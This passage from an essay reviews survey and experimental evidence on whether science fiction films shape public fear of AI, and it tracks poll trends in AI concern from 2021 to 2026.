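In the March interviews, respondents also typed, in their own words, the first thing that came to mind when they thought about artificial intelligence. Two people then sorted the answers into categories.

| Kind of answer | People | Share of the 1,936 | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology in general | 935 | 48% | Robots (554), computers (245) |
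| Danger or loss of control | 260 | 13% | Takeover or the end of the world (56), surveillance (39), job losses (38) |
| A fictional portrayal | 203 | 11% | *The Terminator* or Skynet (35), *I, Robot* or its star Will Smith (15) |
| A particular product or use | 174 | 9% | Alexa (45), Siri (30), self-driving vehicles (22) |
| Social progress | 172 | 9% | AI as helpful (61), a better future (31) |

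Fewer than 2% of respondents thought first of *The Terminator*, and more thought of Amazon's voice assistant. About 3% mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. Brewer and colleagues classify answers about danger under a "Pandora's box" frame. Only about 1% of respondents mentioned both such a danger and a fictional portrayal.

Science fiction viewing had no reliable connection with answers about danger. If anything, people who watched more gave slightly fewer of them, whereas we would expect them to give more if the danger came from the fiction. Each step up in viewing did raise the odds that someone would name a fictional portrayal, by about a third. Each step up in following technology news, by contrast, raised the odds of an answer about danger by 34% and lowered the odds of naming a film or a fictional character.

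People who named a fictional machine supported AI about as much as everyone else, whereas those who mentioned a danger were 0.26 points less supportive and those who mentioned progress were 0.39 points more supportive. Someone may think first of HAL, the computer that murders astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, because they like the film rather than because they fear AI.

These results fit the idea that people get their images of AI from fiction but more of their worries from the news. However, journalists often illustrate stories about AI with film characters, so some of the fear that readers pick up from the news may come indirectly from films.

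The survey also gives some support to the view that public fears of AI come from science fiction. Brewer and colleagues examined 114 news stories about AI from the months of the survey and found that 55% presented it as progress and 33% as a danger. Among their respondents, however, 13% mentioned danger and 9% progress. The balance of news coverage doesn't explain this difference, and the researchers think that people were also drawing on their own reasoning and on images from the wider culture. Science fiction is an obvious possible source of those images.

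The answers were also very short, and many were a single word. More than a quarter of respondents mentioned robots, but we can't tell from the word alone whether a given respondent was picturing a car factory or a metal skeleton with red eyes.

### Smaller surveys

Other surveys have mostly found that people who know more science fiction are *less* worried about machines, but their samples are weaker.

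In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were. The correlation was −0.28, much stronger than the link in the Chapman survey and in the opposite direction. Three films with sympathetic robots (*Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*) were each weakly linked to warmer attitudes. *The Terminator* and the other films with sinister machines had no reliable link to attitudes.

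These respondents are a poor guide to the general public, though that doesn't make the correlation wrong. Riek and colleagues found 132 of them at a London cinema event in 2010, where the audience had bought tickets for an undisclosed film, dressed up in unusual clothes and explored a warehouse full of actors before the screening. The film was *Blade Runner*, and the researchers questioned people who were about to enter a room containing a real robot that could mimic faces. The other 155 answered online after seeing notices on Facebook and elsewhere.

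Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* describes a survey by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues of 379 people aged 60 to 86. The researchers asked them to list up to three films they remembered that featured a robot. Those who listed more films were less anxious about robots, and this seemed to hold even when the robots they remembered were threatening. That doesn't fit well with the idea that memorable killer robots make people afraid. But everyone in the survey remembered at least one film, so the comparison is between people who could name one and people who could name two or three. Naming three may reflect a good memory or an interest in robots as much as having seen many films about them.

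More recent surveys have found mixed results. In February 2024, researchers surveyed 1,015 American adults online about two technologies that don't yet exist: copying a human mind into a computer, and altering other planets so that people could live on them. Frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of both, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Neither technology is AI, but the result for copied minds suggests that viewers don't simply absorb the mood of what they watch, since the television series *Black Mirror* has shown copied minds being kept as prisoners and repeatedly electrocuted.

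A survey of 601 Californians in early 2025, when most people had heard of chatbots, provides some evidence that fears of AI come from science fiction. Respondents who watched more science fiction were less likely to think that AI would be good for agriculture, by 0.11 points per step on a four-point scale. The researchers found this surprising and wondered whether viewers were thinking of the barren land and hunger in post-apocalyptic films. But viewing had no reliable link with the ten other opinions they measured, including whether AI would be good for society as a whole. If there were no real links and the eleven results were independent, the chance of at least one looking this convincing would still be about one in ten. It would also be strange if films about machines exterminating humanity made people worry only about AI in farming.

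The Chapman survey and the panel survey deserve the most weight, because they are the largest and recruited their participants at random. One found a tiny link with fear and the other found no link with opposition. Those results fit *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on how science fiction affects views of AI and robots. Pintér concludes that fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on their opinions is complicated and depends heavily on context. The review also cites Jenny Kitzinger, a researcher who interviewed scientists and policymakers about other technologies and argues that science fiction serves scientists as an "alibi". By blaming it for the public's fears, they can dismiss those fears without discussing them, although nobody has established how the films affect opinion.

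### Self-selection

Self-selection could explain the warm attitudes in the smaller surveys. Riek and colleagues point out that people who enjoy science fiction are likely to be interested in technology in the first place. It could also explain the small link between viewing and fear in the Chapman survey, which questioned each person only once and so can't show which came first.

Surveys could even miss a harmful effect if people who watch science fiction were already much keener on technology than average. Science fiction might make every viewer a little more afraid of AI and still leave them as favourable to it as everyone else, or more so. A survey would then find no link between viewing and attitudes, or find that viewers are more favourable. Someone who believes that science fiction causes fear of AI could explain away most of the results in this section in this way.

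Adjusting for other differences helps only with traits that the researchers measured. Brewer and colleagues' panel design deals with self-selection better than the other surveys here, because they recorded each person's opinion of AI in March and could separate fans' existing enthusiasm from later changes. If films were steadily making fans less favorable to AI, fans should have turned against it relative to non-viewers with the same starting opinion, but on average they did not. However, the panel covers only half a year, and an unusual one, since it began with the first pandemic lockdowns.

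### The exposure ceiling

As with television and crime, comparing heavy and light viewers can miss an influence that has reached both groups. This matters for AI because few people have avoided films about it altogether. In February 2016, pollsters for CBS News' *60 Minutes/Vanity Fair poll* (2016) telephoned 1,021 American adults and asked them to choose the best film about AI from a list of seven. *I, Robot* came first with 27%, followed by *The Terminator* with 18%. Only 19% had seen none of the seven, according to *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021). In that paper's own 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, nearly as many as had learned about it from television reports and commentary (42%) or social media (45%).

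In the 2020 panel survey, the lowest option for viewing was "less often" than a few times a month, so someone who had seen every Terminator film in the cinema but little science fiction since would have counted as a non-viewer. The invented example about heavy and light viewers also sets a limit only on what *heavy* viewing adds, because part of the 22% among the light viewers could come from films too.

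Interviews give some idea of how science fiction reaches people who don't watch it. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. Only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. Some had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from internet jokes or friends. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Of the eight students who said science fiction had not influenced them, seven had mentioned it earlier in the interview.

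That is much higher than the 11% in the American survey, but the students talked for between half an hour and an hour, and the interviewers invited them to imagine a very bad future with AI in it, whereas the Americans typed the first thing that came into their heads. Evidently, people can think of Skynet when asked to imagine a disaster, even if it isn't what first comes to mind when they think about AI.

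The exposure ceiling limits what these surveys can show, but it could hide a large effect only if a little science fiction influenced attitudes nearly as much as a lot. That is hard to reconcile with the joke about people who have seen *The Terminator* too many times, which depends on the idea that each viewing adds to their fear.

It also means that science fiction can't explain why some people are afraid of AI and others are not, although it might raise the general level of fear. In the Chapman survey, 26% of Americans were afraid or very afraid and 44% were not afraid at all, yet nearly all of them were surrounded by the same films, jokes and magazine covers.

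Comparing countries does not clearly get around the ceiling. Kelley and colleagues asked people what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". The share who expressed some kind of worry was 33% in Canada and 30% in the United States, but 14% in South Korea and 9% in India. Cultural influences, including films, could contribute to differences this large, but so could wealth, employment and news coverage. Hollywood's best-known machines are also famous far beyond the English-speaking world, and the Hungarian students, for instance, named no Hungarian science fiction.

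Vicsek and Pinter asked the students what futures with AI they could imagine and, separately, what they expected. Most of the students described bad futures easily and in detail, often by naming a film, but struggled to describe good ones beyond better healthcare and robots that do the washing-up. The futures they expected were much milder than the bad ones they imagined. Only two of the 60 thought science fiction was highly realistic, and only six thought it was completely unrealistic. The rest typically thought it contained some truth, greatly exaggerated. Those who thought the worst scenarios were possible tended to place them a century or two away. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to the films, which they found one-sided.

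Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and their accounts of what influenced them may be inaccurate. But if other people are like them, science fiction has given nearly everyone a clear picture of how AI could go wrong, though most don't treat it as a forecast. The students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films than the earlier group. They had used real AI systems by then and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions.

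## Experiments that show people science fiction

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-selection by deciding at random who watches what. Suppose a researcher recruits 200 people and tosses a coin for each one, showing a film about a murderous computer to those who get heads and something else to those who get tails. Some of the 200 will already distrust machines and others will love them, but the coin toss has nothing to do with that, so the two groups should contain about the same mix. If the first group ends up more afraid of AI, either the film frightened them or that group happened to include more people who were already fearful. Statisticians can work out how likely the second explanation is, and it becomes less likely as the groups get larger.

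Random assignment balances traits that nobody thought to measure, which adjusting survey results can't do. But it makes only the groups comparable, not subsets of a group, such as gripped and bored viewers. The result also depends on what the other group watched. If they watched a romantic comedy, people shown a film about a murderous computer might report more fear of AI only because the film put them on edge, in which case a film about sharks would have had the same effect.

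### Friendly robots

Markus Appel, the psychologist who tested the kidnapping story with Richter, later ran an experiment with full-length films. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science fiction films from 2012. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which three journalists investigate a man who is building a time machine. Both films are set in the near future and are about equally long, and the students found them equally absorbing, so any difference between the groups should come from the robot and not from science fiction in general.

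The students then used five-point scales to answer questions about humanlike robots that care for old people. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such a robot would do, by 1.00 points. The difference was still 0.97 points about two weeks later, so a single film can affect how people picture a technology for at least that long.

The film's effect on students' willingness to use a robot is much less certain. Students who had seen it were 0.16 points more willing, and 0.12 points more willing two weeks later, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a decrease of about a third of a point to an increase of about two thirds.

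Even so, the paper concludes that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology, based on three linked results. The film made the idea of a care robot 1.00 points clearer. For each extra point of clarity, students rated such robots 0.38 points higher for fit with their own principles and outlook, and for each extra point of fit, they were 0.79 points more willing to use one. Multiplying the three numbers gives a 0.30-point increase in willingness through this route, which was statistically significant both times.

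Random assignment supports only the first link. The other two rest on comparisons between students who gave different answers, and a student who already liked robots would probably score highly on both fit and willingness whatever film they saw. The questions about fit and willingness also overlap heavily. One was whether students were reluctant to imagine service robots supporting elderly people, and another was whether they could imagine using one themselves in old age.

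If the chain added 0.30 points and the total effect was only 0.16, the film must have made students less willing in some other way. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clear idea of a new technology can put people off as well as attract them. That would fit the interviews in Budapest, where most students had a vivid picture of AI from fiction but didn't adopt the fiction's outlook.

A shorter story had a clearer effect on feelings. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) had 75 people at the Ars Electronica museum in Austria meet Telenoid, a small humanlike robot designed for conversations with someone far away. Before the meeting, some visitors read a leaflet of facts about the robot, some read nothing, and some read a science fiction story. The story introduces Telenoid as "a communication robot of the new interstellar time" that helps people on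 Earth keep up their relationships (quoted in EEJournal's *Giving a robot an origin story*). Visitors who read the story found the robot less eerie than those who read the leaflet, apparently because it seemed more human to them. *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, a conference report by Mara, Appel and colleagues on a Telenoid experiment with the same number of participants, also found that people thought the robot more useful, and were more willing to adopt it, when it was presented as a fictional character.

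The groups were small, about 25 people each, and the story was about the same robot they met a few minutes later. Still, fiction made a real machine less unsettling and plain information did not, which is the opposite of what people who blame science fiction would expect. A nastier story might well have made Telenoid more unsettling. Appel and colleagues say that films in which a new technology is the dangerous product of human arrogance could have worse effects than *Robot and Frank*, but neither experiment used one.

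Experiments on other frightening stories, such as the murder in the shopping centre, would be a risky way to fill that gap. Appel and colleagues cite work by the psychologist David Rapp and colleagues, who gave readers the same kind of information in either an ordinary setting or a fantastic one. Readers used information from both kinds of story to answer questions about the real world, but less often when the story was fantastic. People may therefore find it easier to keep a story about Skynet separate from real life than one about a stabbing in a shopping centre.

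### Reminders of killer robots

Autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Campaigners who want to ban them call them "killer robots", and their opponents reply that the campaigners are using popular culture to scare the public. In a survey experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether popular culture does make people more afraid of these weapons. They describe the experiment in an article for the political science site Good Authority.

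Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and tested whether calling them "killer robots" changed their answers. They also asked which hit films and television series people had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half answered this question before the ones about weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

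In the experiment, science fiction influenced political opinion only among people who had seen a great many of the films. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and more strongly opposed if they had answered the question about films first. In the sample as a whole, neither the label "killer robots" nor thinking about the films first increased opposition. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that people supported a ban just as much when the question used neutral language.

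The first finding is a survey correlation, and people choose to be fans, so the films may not have caused their opinions. The second is better evidence because the order of the questions was random. It suggests that films affect fans' opinions when something brings them to mind, as the availability heuristic would predict. But the list is also a stronger reminder for someone who has seen fifteen of the films than for someone who has seen two. The experiment therefore can't show whether years of viewing made fans more sensitive to reminders or the list reminded them of more films.

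For the claim about the public, the lack of an effect on people who aren't devoted fans matters more. They are the majority, and an effect confined to fans can't explain why so many other Americans oppose these weapons. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their fears of letting machines decide whom to kill, only a few mentioned science fiction. The rest gave moral and practical reasons. Young and Carpenter concluded that the opposition comes mainly from legitimate worries about the weapons themselves. However, their experiment only reminded people of films they had already seen, so it didn't test how those films affected them the first time.

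In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures from science fiction. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 interviews with 1,936 Americans that began the panel survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, which the researchers call a "social progress" frame. A second group read the "Pandora's box" frame, that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

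People in each of these groups also saw one of three sets of pictures, or no pictures, chosen at random. The first set showed the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of an *Avengers* film. The second showed Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and the third showed two real, rather cute household robots. Everyone then answered the panel survey's questions about support for AI, scored from 0 to 4.

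The pictures made no reliable difference on their own, but the words made a small one. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the alarming one. Neither figure differed reliably from the 2.50 average among people who read no sentence.

Words and pictures did affect support when combined. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the alarming sentence and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people didn't know how to interpret the pictures until they read a sentence with a similar message. *The Terminator* could plausibly matter in this way, since a picture of one of its robots could make a warning in a news article more effective even if the picture has no effect by itself.

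But the effect is probably smaller than 0.48 points, because that is the gap between the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of only about 120 people each. Even if the words and pictures had no effect, the highest and lowest of sixteen groups that size would typically differ by about 0.3 points. Some of the effect is likely to be real, though, because chance alone would be unlikely to put the extremes just where we would expect them. Even people who had just seen Skynet and read about the end of humanity were still, on average, slightly on the favourable side of 2, the midpoint of the scale.

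In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis (Obozintsev, 2018), university students read full-length articles with the same two kinds of message, which we might expect to have more effect than one sentence and two pictures. The alarming article had no detectable effect on their emotions or their opinions of AI. An article combining hope and alarm produced stronger *positive* emotions, which was the only effect. Students still mentioned killer robots when they answered in their own words.

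### Warnings presented as fact

Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments with nonfiction warnings about AI catastrophe, taken from news reports, articles and a public talk. These warnings have changed opinion more reliably than science fiction has. They are relevant because they describe much the same events as the films do. They also test another possible cause of fear, since Jensen Huang complained partly that the industry itself frightens people with stories about the end of the world.

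The largest of these studies, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

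Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. This is good evidence of a modest effect. However, on a ten-point version of the same question in the third experiment, the rise was only 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The question also asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so people could give a higher rating because they had become convinced that AI is capable of wiping out humanity, without thinking that it will.

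The headlines about catastrophe did not make extinction people's main concern. Even when they had just read about the end of humanity, participants consistently thought that AI was more likely to cause harms such as misinformation and job losses. The headlines also did not reliably make them less worried about those harms, although many critics of such warnings had expected that effect.

A more emotional article may have a stronger effect. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes a master's dissertation at Oxford for which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about AI catastrophe or, in the control group, none. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) All three articles explained how powerful AI could cause a disaster through misuse or by escaping human control. One focused on the dangers, one focused on promising ways to prevent them, and one moved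 from fear to hope. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's.

Johanna also asked about policy, and the answers complicate the argument that frightening stories lead to regulation. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not reliable. People who felt more afraid supported regulation more, but so did people who thought it would work, and the hopeful article was better at persuading readers that it would. Johanna warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so the finer details may not hold up.

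Two studies from 2026 lack a proper control group. In the first, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 97 Americans before and after they read several pages from three published articles about the dangers of AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. They also had less confidence that testing can make AI safe, although the questions about testing were different the second time, which could account for some of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether opinions had changed about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to the plot of *The Terminator*.

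In the main part of the study, another 718 people read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of the articles described the systems in human terms, for example by discussing how they "think", and half avoided such language. The language made little or no difference to people's opinions, including their opinions about losing control. So the readers of the alarming articles were probably reacting to what the articles claimed, rather than to the way they talked about computers, even where it resembled science fiction.

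In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk, and Kestin put counterarguments to him afterwards. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the chance of extinction or a similar disaster if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% about an hour later.

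People who come to an evening talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title are not typical, and some may have raised their estimates because the speaker wanted them to. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject beforehand, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and 2 lowered them. If the same is true of stories, a film about AI should affect people who know little about the subject more than those who have already heard the arguments.

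An article of a few pages can produce some fear of AI disaster, so people probably don't need films to acquire it. But none of the researchers gave another group the same events as a short story or a film, so we can't tell whether fiction would have produced more fear, less or the same amount. In Green and Brock's experiment, presenting a story as news or as fiction made almost no difference, but nobody in these studies tested whether that is true of stories about AI.

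### How to test the claim properly

None of these researchers showed people a frightening film about AI. Those who gave people a story used one about friendly robots. Young and Carpenter used a list of titles, Bingaman and colleagues used pictures with a sentence, and the studies that measured beliefs about extinction used factual warnings. Together, the studies show that a story can make a robot more familiar or less eerie, and that a warning can make a catastrophe seem more likely. A good film about a murderous computer probably has some effect, but we don't know how large it is or how long it lasts.

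A proper test would need many more people than watched *Robot and Frank*. With 28 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least three quarters of a standard deviation, which is far larger than most effects of stories. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group. Even a difference that small is roughly equivalent to 29% of the public being afraid instead of 26%.

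The choice of comparison group matters just as much. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite security. The stories made the risks feel closer by 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading an expert's short account of the same scenario, and by 0.80 to 0.90 compared with writing about an unrelated topic. The second effect is more than twice as large because it includes the effect of hearing about the risk at all.

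An experiment with four groups could answer most of the questions about AI. Each group would watch one film or programme a month for six months. The first would watch films in which AI turns on people, such as *The Terminator*; the second, equally frightening films without AI, such as ones about sharks or plagues; the third, films with likeable machines, such as *WALL-E*; and the fourth, factual programmes about the dangers of AI. If the first group became more afraid of AI than the second, the cause would be the films' depiction of AI rather than general nervousness. The third group would show whether films with likeable machines reassure people as much as films with hostile ones alarm them, and the fourth would show whether fiction has more influence than factual programmes.

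The researchers should ask about AI some weeks before the first film, in a long survey on many subjects, so that participants don't guess the purpose. After the films, they should ask separately how afraid people feel, how likely they think particular outcomes are, and what they want the government to do, because a film can move worry and expectation in opposite directions, as *The Day After Tomorrow* did. Extinction, unemployment and fraud also need separate questions. The researchers should repeat the survey a month and a year later. When analyzing the results, they should keep every participant in their original group, including people who skipped the films, because those who stop watching may be the most easily frightened.

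This experiment would still have the problem of the exposure ceiling, because it would measure the effect of six more films on people who have watched such films all their lives. A small effect would disprove the joke about people who have seen the film too many times, but it would not show how afraid the public would be if the films had never existed. Teenagers who haven't seen any yet would make better participants, if their parents agreed, though they too will have picked up some of the same ideas from jokes and games.

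Researchers could also try to reduce the films' influence by pointing out their specific errors, a method that largely worked with historical films. One group would learn exactly what *The Terminator* gets wrong, and another would learn what a film about something else gets wrong. The corrections would have to leave out any reassurance about real AI, because reassurance could reduce fear whatever its source. If the first group stopped believing the film's errors and became much less afraid, that would be strong evidence that the errors had been sustaining the fear. If they stopped believing the errors but stayed just as afraid, the fear would probably have some other cause.

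## What people say they fear, and when the fear grew

If people learned their fear of AI from films, the worries they describe should resemble film plots, and the fear should have grown when the films came out. We can check both predictions against opinion polls. Several of the most useful polls date from September 2026, just after AI systems had broken into real computers and the heads of AI companies had asked for a slowdown, so they also show how people respond when real events start to resemble film plots.

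### Britain before ChatGPT

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK. They asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 people answered. About 42% gave a plausible description, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. The researchers thought robots were a less accurate answer, since much AI has no body, and worried that associating AI with robots could draw attention to armed machines and away from biased algorithms. Films usually give AI a body, so they may well have contributed to this association.

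Only 14 of the 622 respondents mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, a film whose title contains the phrase they had been asked to explain, and two named *The Terminator*. About 8% expressed anxiety without being asked about it, but many of them wrote only something like "scary" or "creepy", so their answers don't show where the anxiety came from.

The researchers then described eight possible futures and asked how people felt about each. The most common concerns, at 51% each, were that machines would replace humans in jobs and relationships, and that people would come to prefer AI's company to one another's. The next most common, at 45%, was that computers might become "more powerful than us". This is the closest of the eight to *The Terminator*, though the description included no killing.

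Men were more likely than women to have heard of this last idea (48% against 39%), and the researchers suggest that this is because science fiction has mostly been aimed at boys. If knowing the story made people afraid, we might expect men to be more afraid of AI than women. But in a large American poll from 2025, 70% of women and 61% of men did not trust AI to be safe. The two surveys come from different countries and are years apart, so this is only weak evidence against science fiction as the source of the fear.

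### The reasons people give

That American poll, Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), also asked people in what ways they thought AI was unsafe, and 4,565 typed an answer. Civiqs left out those who thought AI was safe or weren't sure, and sorted everyone else by the concern they expressed most strongly.

| Main reason for calling AI unsafe | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinformation, mistakes and false output | 21% |
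| Malicious use by bad actors | 14% |
| Lack of control and regulation | 12% |
| Dependence and loss of critical thinking | 11% |
| Lost jobs and other social or economic effects | 9% |
| Deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud | 8% |
| AI becoming autonomous, or a "Terminator scenario" | 8% |
| Privacy and data security | 7% |
| Bias | 7% |
| Environmental impact | 2% |
| Cheating and other effects on education | 1% |

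The question should have favoured the film explanation, because the word "unsafe" invites answers about killer machines more than a general question about AI would. Even so, only about one person in twelve gave a machine takeover as their main reason. Many of those people did name *The Terminator*, Skynet or another story. Fiction clearly affects how they talk about the danger, and it may be why some of them believe in it. But if films were the whole cause of the fear in that group and had no effect on anyone else, they would account for a twelfth of the reasons Americans gave. (The true share of people with this worry is higher than 8%, since someone who put fraud first and Skynet second counts only under fraud.)

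Most of the other rows have a matching film. The passengers in *WALL-E* depend on machines so completely that they can barely walk. In *The Running Man* (1987), a television network fakes footage of a man's death. Before HAL kills anyone, it reports a fault that doesn't exist. With so many films to choose from, nearly any worry will resemble one, so the test is useful only if we limit the claim to the plot its advocates usually have in mind, in which machines turn on humanity.

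The wording of the answers suggests more ordinary sources. One person complained that AI had given them incorrect information several times, which sounds like someone who has used a chatbot. Another wrote "AI doesn't scare me" but said they were scared of capitalists who want to replace workers with it. The top concerns are similar in other surveys. Travis M. compared 16 concerns for the research site Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the others. Authoritarian control is also a common theme in fiction, but the villains in those stories are usually people.

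Job loss came only fifth in the Civiqs list, probably because people don't think of unemployment as a question of safety. When pollsters ask about jobs directly, large majorities are pessimistic. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which asked about the next ten years, the figure was 79%. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his top concern was losing his job. He imagined "a train of self-driving trucks" running up and down the interstate day and night, a vivid image that came from thinking about his own road rather than from a film.

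Fear of extinction is also widespread when pollsters ask about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

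When the alternative is misuse, a fear resembling *The Terminator* comes first for 33% of the public, far more than the 8% in the Civiqs poll. The news between the two polls probably explains some of the difference. The form of the question explains some too, because people choosing between two dangers don't have to think of either themselves. In the 2020 panel survey, only about 3% brought up a takeover or the end of the world unprompted. Most people seem to agree that the film plot is worrying if you describe it to them, but relatively few bring it up.

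So the prediction about content holds for fear of AI takeover and fails for most other fears. Films could plausibly explain why people worry about takeover, but anyone who uses them to explain why the public dislikes AI in general has to account for why people talk about misinformation, fraud and unemployment.

### Why the polls don't line up

Testing the prediction about timing requires polls that repeated the same question over a long period. Our World in Data points out that such polls are rare and that most surveys of opinion about AI are snapshots.

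Comparing polls that asked different questions can create a false trend. In March 2026, YouGov asked whether "a technology" *will* cause the end of the human race, without specifying AI, and found that 41% of Americans were concerned. In mid-September, a poll for *Politico* found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. By the end of that month, Quinnipiac had asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten human survival, and its figure was 73%. On a chart, these results would look like a rise of 32 points in six months. But a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be unconcerned by YouGov's question and quite concerned by Quinnipiac's without having changed their mind.

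Poll results also depend on the available answers. Gallup found in 2026 that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, while Quinnipiac's figure in September was 53%. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer. Quinnipiac reported only "more harm", "more good" and no opinion, and asked about people's day-to-day lives instead of society in general.

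### The rise since 2021

Pew has the longest useful series. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the percentages who were more concerned:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
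| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise, from 37% to 52%, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so most people first heard of it between those surveys. Overall concern hardly changed after that, but it rose among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%.

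In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The trend among young adults was again different, with the share falling from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rising to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Their job prospects may be part of the reason. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026.

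The jump in 2023 coincided with new films about dangerous AI. *M3GAN*, about a murderous doll, came out in January, and a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain came out in July. Both films had sequels in 2025, *Mission: Impossible* in May and *M3GAN* in June, but Pew's figure for that year was slightly lower than the year before, and Gallup's was nine points lower than in 2023. Annual polls are too infrequent to rule out a brief effect, but they don't show fear rising whenever such films come out.

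More people were also using AI. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. The public became more negative as AI became more familiar, which doesn't fit well with Jensen Huang's suggestion that people fear AI because it is unknown. But people who use AI more often tend to view it more favorably. In the Civiqs poll, 72% of daily users called AI a good thing, compared with 22% of those who never used it in their personal lives. People who like AI are more likely to use it, so we can't tell how much of that gap comes from experience.

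Some fears have also grown while others have shrunk. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race had grown since March of that year, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. A single cause that made people more afraid of AI in general would not explain both changes.

### The parties separate

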